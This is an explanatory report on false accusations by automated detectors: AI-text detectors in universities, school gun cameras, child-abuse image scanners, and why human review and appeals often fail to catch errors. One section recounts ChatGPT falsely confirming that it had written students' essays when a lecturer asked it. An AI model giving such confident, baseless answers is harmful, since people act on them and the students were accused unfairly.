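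Editing can make human text harder to tell from machine text. Park and colleagues compared documents written before ChatGPT with the same documents after a professional editor had corrected the English. Editing cut the false positive rate of the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. A student who pays a human proofreader can therefore become more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector the university uses.

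Editing can also hide AI use. In *Trusting AI to detect AI?*, a mixed editing strategy let up to 88% of AI-generated content escape detection. A study of 81 essays suggests that Turnitin may overstate small amounts of AI text and understate large amounts, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). If so, a student who let a chatbot rewrite one paragraph could be charged too harshly, and a student who used one for most of an essay could be charged too leniently.

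### A 1% error rate over a whole degree

Turnitin aims to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents, counting a document as flagged only if it scores 20% or more. The University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin* concludes from this that about one in every 100 claims of AI use is likely to be false. That confuses the share of human-written documents that are flagged (the false positive rate) with the share of flagged documents that are human-written (one minus the precision), which also depends on how many students cheat.

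*AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do) cites a survey in which 12% of British undergraduates put AI-generated text straight into their assessed work in 2026, up from 3% in 2024. Suppose the same percentages of essays contained such text, and a detector caught 90% of those essays and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. About one flag in four would have been wrong in 2024 and one in 13 in 2026, but an honest student's risk of being flagged would have been 1% in both years.

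For a single student, the risk builds up over a degree. If each honest essay has a 1% chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, then over 40 essays:

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because students keep their vocabulary and habits from one essay to the next. In the invented example below, the average rate is still 1%, but one student in ten writes in a style that the detector often mistakes for AI.

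| Honest students | False positive rate per essay | Average false flags in 40 essays | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If all had the same risk | 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| Nine in ten, with an ordinary style | 0.5% | 0.2 | 18% |
| One in ten, with a style the detector misreads | 5.5% | 2.2 | 90% |

When the same total number of false flags clusters on certain students, about 25% of students get at least one, instead of 33%. Most students then face a lower risk than average, but a few are almost certain to be accused before they finish a degree.

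Clustering also makes repeated flags misleading. If every honest student had the same 1% risk of a false flag on each essay, fewer than one in 100 would get three or more in 40 essays, and a panel could reasonably doubt that three flags arose by chance. In the unlucky group, 38% would get that many. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes an autistic student in England or Wales whom a university penalised after a flag and later cleared. The same software had flagged an earlier piece of the student's work, which also turned out to be entirely human-written.

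Even a low false positive rate produces many false flags across a university's papers. According to Do, Vanderbilt University in Tennessee had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year and calculated that a 1% rate would mean about 750 false flags. This assumes that students wrote all the papers themselves, so the real number would be somewhat lower. Pangram made no mistakes on 1,992 texts, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or around 110 false flags in 75,000 honest papers.

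### Thousands of referrals in Australia

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents that Bergin describes. These cases are referrals, and some of the students had cheated, but some headlines and summaries report the total as the number of students falsely accused. The university calls the figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that AI use accounted for roughly half of the breaches it confirmed.

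These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. Half of the confirmed breaches involved AI, so there could be at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches, unless many cases changed category. The dismissed quarter would account for another 1,500 referrals, which leaves more than half with neither outcome. Either the internal figures are too high, as the university claims, or most of its accusations never led to a confirmed breach.

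One of the people it cleared, a nursing student called Madeleine, waited six months with her transcript marked "results withheld". She was applying for graduate jobs at the time and believes this is partly why she didn't get one. Officials also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to show they had not used AI, which put the burden of proof on the accused. The university has since stopped doing this.

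Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* tells staff not to refer a student on the basis of Turnitin's detector alone. The university says it immediately dismissed any case that had no other evidence, but Bergin's documents indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

The guidance lists other signs of AI use, some of which are much stronger evidence than others. An invented reference is strong evidence that something is wrong, and anyone can check it. But the list also includes an "absence of typographical errors", which is equally true of work that a student has proofread. If a lecturer adds this sign to a detector's score, the case appears to rest on two pieces of evidence, although both may be the result of careful writing.

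### Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay

In May 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught agriculture at Texas A&M University–Commerce, pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT answered that it had. Mumm told the class, many of whom were about to graduate, that everyone would get an "incomplete" for now and that those he judged guilty would receive a zero, Inside Higher Ed reports.

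ChatGPT was not a detector of either kind described above, and it had no record of what it had written for other users, so it could not look up the answer. It produced a plausible reply to a question that already suggested an answer, as it did when Fred Riehl asked about a lawsuit. Antony Haynes, an American lawyer, later showed ChatGPT seven excerpts he had written before the pandemic. ChatGPT gave each at least a 30% chance of being AI-written, and one a 60% to 80% chance, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*.

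Texas A&M University-Commerce said that no student failed or missed graduation because of the incident. It cleared several students, one admitted using ChatGPT, and others chose to write a new assignment. That one admission does not show that Mumm's method worked, because a test that flags everyone will also flag anyone who is guilty.

This method is still unsafe with newer models. Qinghao Guan and Yangxi Han tested ChatGPT-4o as an essay detector in a study of 156 science and engineering students in China. Student Voice AI's *A ChatGPT-4o essay-detection test highlights false-positive risks* reports that the model recognised some AI-assisted writing but could still wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated.

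### A student wins in court

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, wrote a history essay in November 2024 with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor gave it a zero and reported him after Turnitin returned a score of 100%. That score is the share of the text that Turnitin classed as AI-written and, like the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case, is not the probability of guilt.

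Newby denied using AI to write the essay. The professor reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that can correct grammar and generate text. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Adelphi upheld the charge and sent him to a plagiarism workshop, and he sued.

On 28 January 2026 a New York judge annulled the finding against Newby and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) found the accusation "without valid basis and devoid of reason", mainly because the professor had undermined it himself. After the university found Newby responsible, the professor emailed him that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and encouraged him to object again. Marber also found that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the results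 from the other two detectors, and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal.

Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or whether a university may rely on one, so a university that follows its own rules could still win a similar case. The parents' detector results should have been considered, but they would not have settled the matter either, because detectors disagree so much that a guilty student can often find one that returns 0%.

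### Switching detectors off, or keeping them

Turnitin's website, as quoted in the ABA Journal, warns universities against using its detector's result as the "sole basis" for punishing anyone. The company marks scores below 20% with an asterisk because they are less reliable. It also found more false positives in the first and last few sentences of a document, and changed how it counts those sentences. The errors may be more common there because introductions and conclusions are often the most conventional parts of an essay.

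OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). Vanderbilt turned off Turnitin's detector after estimating how many papers it could wrongly flag. Aformeziem lists other universities that stopped using AI detection: the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses in 2024, Waterloo in Canada in September 2025, and Curtin in Australia in January 2026. Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

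The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's detector but says it does not treat the result as definitive proof. Its student union, UMSU, describes a hearing in which the student was asked only whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

The case for keeping detectors has become stronger as the best ones have improved. Students who do their own work lose out when others get good marks for a chatbot's work, and text pasted straight from a chatbot is now easy to catch. In Epoch AI's test, each of the three commercial detectors missed at most 1% of AI texts written from a basic prompt, though they missed 10% to 18% when the AI imitated a particular author. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide what false positive rate it can accept, then set the detector's threshold to meet it. With a cap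 of 0.5%, Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text in their collection. They recommend a strict cap for schools and universities, partly so that students who only use AI to correct their grammar are unlikely to be flagged.

A university would have to set that cap using its own students' work, including work by non-native speakers, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the detector. Essays from before ChatGPT would work well for this, since any flag on them is false. Even then, the detector can only estimate whether AI wrote the text. Its score doesn't show whether the course allowed AI, and CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* points out that a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed.

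False accusations continue after a university switches off its detector, because lecturers still act on hunches. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* cites studies in which even experienced teachers could not reliably recognise AI text, though they could be very confident that they had. Six months after Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's detector, one of its students complained online about being accused over the wording of a patient's heart rate, and asked how else anyone was supposed to write it.

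Aformeziem recommends staged drafts and oral examinations, but acknowledges that these take more staff time. Asking students to explain their work tests their understanding far better than any detector score, but an examiner can also misinterpret what they say. At one English university, a student who had grown up speaking another language told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google, and the panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The higher education ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

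## How scanners for weapons and child abuse images raise false alarms

Schools that scan for guns and online platforms that scan for images of child abuse accept false alarms that a university would not tolerate from an essay detector, because they are much less willing to miss a real case. A university can set its detector to flag almost nobody, but it will then miss some cheats.

### The price of a missed gun

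Suppose a camera system gives a probability p that an object is a gun. Let M be the harm of missing a real gun and F the harm of a false alarm. Raising an alert does less expected harm than staying silent when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a school considers a missed gun 999 times as bad as a false alarm, it should want an alert whenever the probability that an object is a gun is above 0.1%. When that probability is only just above 0.1%, 999 in 1,000 alerts will be false. Since guns in schools are rare, most of the objects that trigger an alert will be harmless.

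The harm done by a false alarm, F, depends on what happens after the alert. It is tiny if someone glances at a picture and dismisses it, but much larger if armed police arrive. If missing a gun is only nine times as bad as sending armed police to an innocent pupil, police should come only when the probability that the gun is real, p, is above 10%. A low threshold for the software is therefore defensible if people apply a higher one before calling the police.

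A system run by the security company ZeroEyes at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida mistook a clarinet for a rifle, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. The school went into lockdown and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the clarinet's owner hiding in the band room, dressed in a military costume for a themed dress-up day.

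### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. The school's cameras were connected to Gun Detect, software from Omnilert that looks for objects resembling firearms. Omnilert's staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to a school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). According to a lawsuit by Allen and three friends, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, and the reviewers forwarded the alert.

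Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
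| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to the local news outlet The Banner's account of a report by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause users to miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

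The district says that principals receive these alerts only for awareness, and that its safety office decides whether to call the police. But the principal had a picture of an apparent gun and a direct line to an officer, so she could bypass that office without meaning to. By the time officers set out, the alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no mention that it came from software or that someone from their own department had helped cancel the alert.

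Allen told The Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp packet. The lawsuit alleges that they also handcuffed and searched his three friends. According to his grandfather, a month later Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where he had been sitting.

GovTech reports that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. The district's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do". Both were right in a narrow sense, since the software was meant to send doubtful images to people who could reject them, and three people rejected this one within two minutes. But the design also sent the alert to twelve other people and made the cancellation easy to miss.

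Accounts of what caused the false alarm differ. A company spokesperson blamed the way the packet was lit and other problems with the image. The inspector general attributed the alert mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. When police showed Allen the image and said it looked like a gun, he disagreed.

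The inspector general also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", noting that it looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. This is weak evidence, because face recognition algorithms can produce more false matches for Black people without being given anyone's race, and a camera may capture a dark object in a dark hand less clearly. Comparing false alarm rates for pupils of different races would be a better test. Allen's grandfather, who believes race played a part, also asks whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which no test of the software can answer.

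The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which include reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The four students sued Omnilert, the county and the school board on 17 November 2026, seeking damages and an order stopping the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures. *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil-rights group representing them, proposes logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. This would address the failure at Kenwood more directly, and would work even if a principal missed the message.

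### What the gun-detection figures measure

The lawsuit claims that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County were false positives. The inspector general's narrower findings were that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would require a police call.

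As Matthews points out, some of the other 99% of alerts showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look, so they were not all software mistakes. But unless Allen's alert was very different from the others, its alleged 90% score can't mean there was a 90% chance the police were needed.

The inspector general's figures also can't be used to calculate a false positive rate. The district received "thousands" of alerts in two years. Five thousand would be about seven a day across the county, nearly all of them unnecessary.

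Evolv makes scanners that screen people as they enter a building or station. When police tested them in the New York subway in 2024, they made 2,749 scans and got 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. They also recovered 12 knives, CBS News reports. If every knife set off an alarm, about one alarm in 11 was correct. At the same false positive rate, a station that screened 10,000 passengers a day would stop around 430 innocent people daily.

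Over seven months at a New York hospital, more than 85% of Evolv's alerts were false alarms and another 14% involved law enforcement officers, according to Gizmodo. Alerts for officers' guns are correct but no more useful to the hospital than false ones. At most 1% of the alerts could have concerned anyone else with a weapon.

TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania disabled a newer detector, Wi-AI, after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school was one of several helping to train it.

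Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, cites a district where a system identified six real firearms. Finding six guns could justify many false alarms if each one took up a few seconds of a guard's time, but far fewer if each one brought armed police.

A low threshold also doesn't guarantee that a system will find a gun. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert's gun detection software. An injured student alleges in a lawsuit that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting, and that Omnilert had not properly disclosed how much detection depends on lighting, distance and camera placement. Lowering the threshold doesn't help the software find a gun that is out of a camera's view, but it does add false alarms elsewhere.

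Parents may not get better data soon. Maryland is running a two-year study of how to detect weapons in schools, but MCSS (2025) states that the published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools and school systems.

### Known images and new ones

Online platforms look for child abuse images in two ways, which produce different errors. The first is to compare each uploaded file with images that people have already identified as illegal. For this, the platform needs to store only a hash (a short digital fingerprint calculated from the file) of each known image.

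An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone crops or resizes a picture. Suppose it has 64 digits, each 0 or 1. The hashes of two unrelated pictures will differ in about 32 digits, while those of a picture and its resized copy may differ in two or three. The system reports a match if two hashes differ in no more than a chosen number of digits. Raising that limit catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more unrelated pictures.

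If two pictures match when at most five digits differ, and each digit behaves like a coin toss, two unrelated pictures have about a 1 in 2 trillion chance of matching. But a platform that checked a billion harmless photos against a list of a million images would make a quadrillion comparisons and get about 450 false matches on average. Real pictures aren't random, so false matches would cluster on those with similar layouts. A person can usually dismiss such a match by looking at both pictures.

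A list of known abuse images can't identify new ones. To find those, platforms can use a classifier, which scores how closely a picture resembles the abuse images it was trained on. A new picture has no original to compare it with, so someone has to judge what it shows, how old the person in it is, and why it was taken.

Suppose a parent photographs a rash on a small child's groin because a doctor has asked for a picture. The image is new, so it shouldn't match any list of known abuse images, but a classifier may give it a high score. It may even be right that the picture shows a naked child. The picture is innocent because it was taken for a doctor, but neither software nor a reviewer can determine that from the picture alone. A more accurate classifier would not solve this problem, because an abuser could take a photo that looks the same.

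If the platform closes the parent's account, the messages that explain the photo may disappear too. If it also adds the photo to a list of known abuse images, later scans will match it perfectly and lead to the same false accusation, as with a wrong entry on a shop's watchlist. A platform can punish many users without involving the police. Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images.

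### Reports that police set aside

American platforms must report apparent child abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes reports on to police forces, including foreign ones. Police may find that many reports don't concern a crime, but the share that don't is different from the scanner's error rate. The invented example below shows why. Each of its 1,000 reports concerns one picture.

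| What police find | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| An illegal image | 550 |
| An image that breaks the platform's rules but not the country's law | 200 |
| Too little information to establish a crime | 150 |
| A harmless picture that the scanner wrongly flagged | 100 |

Police set aside 45% of these reports, but the scanner was clearly wrong in only 10%. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures it wrongly reported, which would be one in five million if the platform scanned 500 million of them.

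The police figure can also make a scanner look more accurate than it is. Suppose the platform's reviewers discarded 900 harmless pictures before sending the 1,000 reports. The scanner would then have flagged 1,900 pictures, of which at least 1,000, or 53%, were harmless. Police would never see the 900 discarded pictures, or any account the platform closed without a report.

The 45% still matters to the people reported, because someone whose picture was lawful may face a home search whether the mistake came from the scanner or from a difference between two countries' laws.

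### Jokes in pupils' messages

Some schools also scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. The simplest software looks for words such as "kill" or "bomb". A language model can use more of the sentence, but it may still process one message without the conversation around it. "I'm going to kill you" could be a threat, a line from a play, or a joking reply to a friend who gave away the end of a film.

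Real threats are so rare that most alerts will be false even if the software is very good. If 10,000 pupils each write 20 messages on each of 180 school days, the software checks 36 million messages a year. If it wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless messages, it raises about 360 false alarms a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on who gets the alert. A counsellor who knows the pupil can ask about a bad joke in a few minutes, and may find that the pupil was only joking but is also unhappy. A police officer who receives the same sentence as a report of a threat has much less information, and an interrogation or arrest is a harsh consequence for a joke. Schools could reasonably set a low threshold for alerting counsellors and a high one for alerting police.

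Claims that such software has saved a life need the same care. An alert may well lead staff to a pupil in danger, and one such case could outweigh hundreds of awkward conversations. But it is hard to know what would have happened without the alert, since a friend or parent might have noticed the danger too. Comparing similar schools with and without the software would give a better estimate, if it counted both the pupils who got help and those whom staff or police wrongly questioned.

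## Why human review and appeals often fail to stop the error

The two safeguards most deployers promise, a human check before anyone acts on the system's result and a way for the accused to appeal, often fail. An AI system mistook Taki Allen's crisp packet for a gun, and police handcuffed him even though three people had cancelled the alert. Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which an investigator had taken part.

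To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the system, such as a bank record showing where a suspect was, and the time and skill to assess it. The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the system and no reason to fear using that authority. A detective who follows a false match can blame the software, but one who drops a correct match may have to explain why a thief went free. If only the second mistake is likely to hurt his career, he will tend to follow the match.

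### Choosing from a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well reviewers could identify people in real Australian passport photos. The software came from Cognitec, whose algorithm British police also use. For each applicant's photo, the software found the eight most similar faces among more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant wasn't in the list.

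| Group | Participants | Lists judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the passport staff, but would never have caught a fraudster. Staff with more years in the job were no more accurate.

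The time limit doesn't explain these results, because students judged only 45.1% of the lists for adult applicants correctly in an earlier experiment without one. A more likely reason is that the algorithm fills the list with the closest look-alikes, which makes the reviewer's task harder than an ordinary comparison of two strangers.

The specialists did better mainly because they picked the wrong face less often; they missed the right face about as often as everyone else. Their caution would help protect innocent people in a police database, but seven people are a small sample, and the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of natural talent.

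People make mistakes even when they compare one photo with a person standing nearby, as an officer does after a live alert. In White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, passport officers accepted 14% of photos that showed someone else.

### How a verdict changes what people see

A reviewer usually knows what the machine has decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Some saw only the photos. Others also saw a verdict, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from a computer or from another human. Each pair appeared with one verdict for some volunteers and the opposite verdict for others, so the verdicts contained no useful information.

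| Verdict shown | Different people judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well in all three conditions, but a "same person" verdict in effect led them to require less resemblance before calling two faces the same.

Verdicts from a human had the same effect as verdicts from a computer, although more volunteers distrusted human judgement than distrusted the computer's. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's conclusion may therefore be no more independent than one who sees the machine's.

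Telling people to ignore a system's verdict on whether two faces match isn't enough to stop them from following it. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people generally did worse when shown a wrong verdict than when shown none. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that participants in that study followed the verdicts despite instructions to ignore them.

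People and algorithms tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, so a reviewer who only compares the two faces again is least useful when the algorithm is most likely to be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that adding a weaker human judgement to the algorithm's can make the result less accurate than the algorithm alone.

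### Evidence against simple obedience

People do not always follow a computer when other evidence contradicts it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, as participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert.

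A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, conducted with civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, again found no automation bias. It also did not find this selective acceptance, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more careful.

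These results fit Howard's finding that human and computer verdicts are equally persuasive, but they don't mean that human review works. If reviewers accept advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, they may reject false flags against some people and confirm equally weak flags against others. An average error rate would not show this difference.

### Doctors and AI advice

Many recent experiments on AI advice involve doctors, whose answers researchers can mark as right or wrong. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions given to about half of the physicians. This group scored significantly lower than the others, so the course did not fully protect them from the errors.

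Links to sources can help people accept bad advice as well as good. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

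The sources mattered most when the physician was right and the model was wrong. If no source seemed to support the model, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. If at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions may also have differed in difficulty. But someone checking a search summary could easily be misled in the same way if it accuses a person and links to an article about a similar case.

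Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reports a much lower figure, with experts abandoning a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. The two results are hard to compare, because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Even so, wrong advice led experts to change 38 correct judgements to incorrect ones, while good advice led them to correct only 29. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to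 make the resulting errors larger.

People are also less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so takes extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fraud office therefore makes false accusations more likely if its staff can confirm a flag with one click but must write a report to dismiss it. Reviewers may also need an easy way to answer "I don't know", which is often the right response to a blurred photo. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to give that answer, even when the advice is wrong.

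Results with real patients may be less worrying. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had made a serious mistake.

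### Whether warnings help

Developers often rely on a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". *The Transparency Trap* (2026) asked participants how much disclaimers influenced them. For AI-generated information, the score was 3.11 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. These scores are a crude measure, because people can't be influenced by a disclaimer they haven't seen, but they give no sign that the banner worked. Some participants took the disclaimer as evidence of honesty, and one became more confident in the information.

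*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 participants, found that more detailed warnings about the risks of using language models for health questions reduced trust in the models but didn't make participants more confident about when to rely on them. Someone who trusts every answer less still doesn't know which ones to check, and may not check any of them.

This weakens the argument based on general warnings, which helped OpenAI in Mark Walters's defamation suit. A specific warning would probably be more useful because readers would learn exactly what is wrong. For example, a search summary that accuses a doctor of a crime could carry the warning "None of the linked articles names this person."

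### Proving that nothing happened

When review fails, the accused usually has to find the error. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt, but many accusations harm people without a trial. A benefit claimant can prove with a payslip that she had a job, but she has no ordinary document to prove that she didn't have another one. An alibi depends on remembering where you were on a particular day, which is harder when the arrest comes long afterward. Police arrested Robert Dillon nine months after the restaurant incident.

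When neither side has good evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses. In the Munich case, Google had the burden and lost. Australian Catholic University put the burden on the accused students, so a student who had kept no notes or search history could lose for lack of evidence.

The accused may also not know what to dispute. Someone arrested after a false facial recognition match needs the source image, since comparing it with his own face may be his best defence. He also needs the match score, the system's threshold and the other candidates it returned. But if the police file records only that a witness picked him from a line-up, his lawyer may never learn that police put him in it because of a facial recognition match.

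Gilman calls hearings in benefit cases essentially useless while the system remains a black box. Companies withhold details as trade secrets, and agencies may not understand the systems they have bought. She also writes that the design of Michigan's notices led people to admit fraud inadvertently.

A low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system is accurate. Michigan eventually reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

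### When the penalty comes first

An appeal is much harder for someone who is already being punished. A claimant whose income has stopped may not be able to pay a lawyer, and may agree to repay money she doesn't owe because she needs the payments to resume. Michigan also gave people 30 days to contest notices that many of them never saw.

Detention makes an error even harder to contest, because a prisoner can't easily collect bank records or look for witnesses. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a face search based on a grainy picture of a partly covered face, and he needed two years to clear his name, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Angela Lipps lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills from jail.

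Winning in the end may not undo such losses. Gilman points out that court remedies often arrive years after the harm, and that a fraud accusation can stay in databases and later cause someone to lose a home or a job.

### Blind review and its limits

In Howard's experiment, volunteers who saw no verdict from the machine had a false positive rate of 19%, compared with 25% for those who saw "same person". Hiding the verdict might therefore have prevented about a quarter of those errors. The rest would have remained, because people are bad at comparing strangers' faces even without seeing a wrong verdict.

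A second blind reviewer can catch some of the false matches that the first one misses, but only if the two make different mistakes. In the invented example below, each reviewer alone stops 70 of 100 false matches and wrongly rejects 10 of 100 correct ones. Police act only if every reviewer accepts the match. In the last row, the second reviewer stops 30% of the false matches that the first accepted.

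| Review | False matches accepted | Correct matches rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 30 | 10 |
| Two reviewers with unrelated errors | 9 | 19 |
| Two reviewers fooled by similar faces | 21 | 19 |

This takes about twice the staff time and loses almost twice as many leads. Real reviewers' results probably fall between the last two rows. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs working together were more accurate than individuals, but no more accurate than their better member.

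Making a review blind is also difficult. An officer who receives one photo to compare with a suspect knows that the algorithm selected it. Adding pairs that the algorithm rejected would hide which ones it selected, much as DWP mixes random loan requests with flagged ones. But staff would have to spend time on cases that nobody suspected.

### Rules against relying on the machine alone

Under New York police rules, a face match is a lead that does not justify an arrest, but this did not protect Trevis Williams. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the crime victim picked him from a photo line-up after a face search, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

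To be useful, a rule requiring independent evidence can't count a line-up that follows from the face match. Detroit's rule excludes such line-ups, and *Osorio v. Kilmer* may encourage other forces to adopt a similar one. Some real culprits will stay free under such a rule because the match is the only evidence against them. New York police made 2,878 arrests from face searches in the first five years. A strict rule would have delayed or prevented some of those arrests, and how many depends on how often officers had independent evidence.

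### Disclosure and written reasons

The Aachen doctor, who could read both the AI's answer and the linked articles, had a court order within four weeks. Dutch parents couldn't see what was missing from their files, and many waited years. The cases differ in other ways, but people are unlikely to be able to correct evidence they can't see.

Agencies have good reason not to publish every input and threshold of a fraud model, because doing so could teach criminals how to avoid detection. That concern is a much weaker reason to refuse to show an accused person the photograph or wage record in her own case. Showing it to her takes staff time, and the agency may need to redact other people's details first.

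A reviewer's written reasons help most if she records her own judgement before she sees the system's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. Reasons that the system supplies are less promising. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants accepted more AI answers when they had a model's explanations than when they had only the source document. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not protect clinicians from biased advice.

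Spending five extra minutes writing down reasons for the decision on each of the 1.1 million claims that California's software flagged would have taken about 92,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 people. An officer watching a live camera may have only seconds to decide whether to approach someone, so she could record her reasons only afterwards.

### Keeping payments going during an appeal

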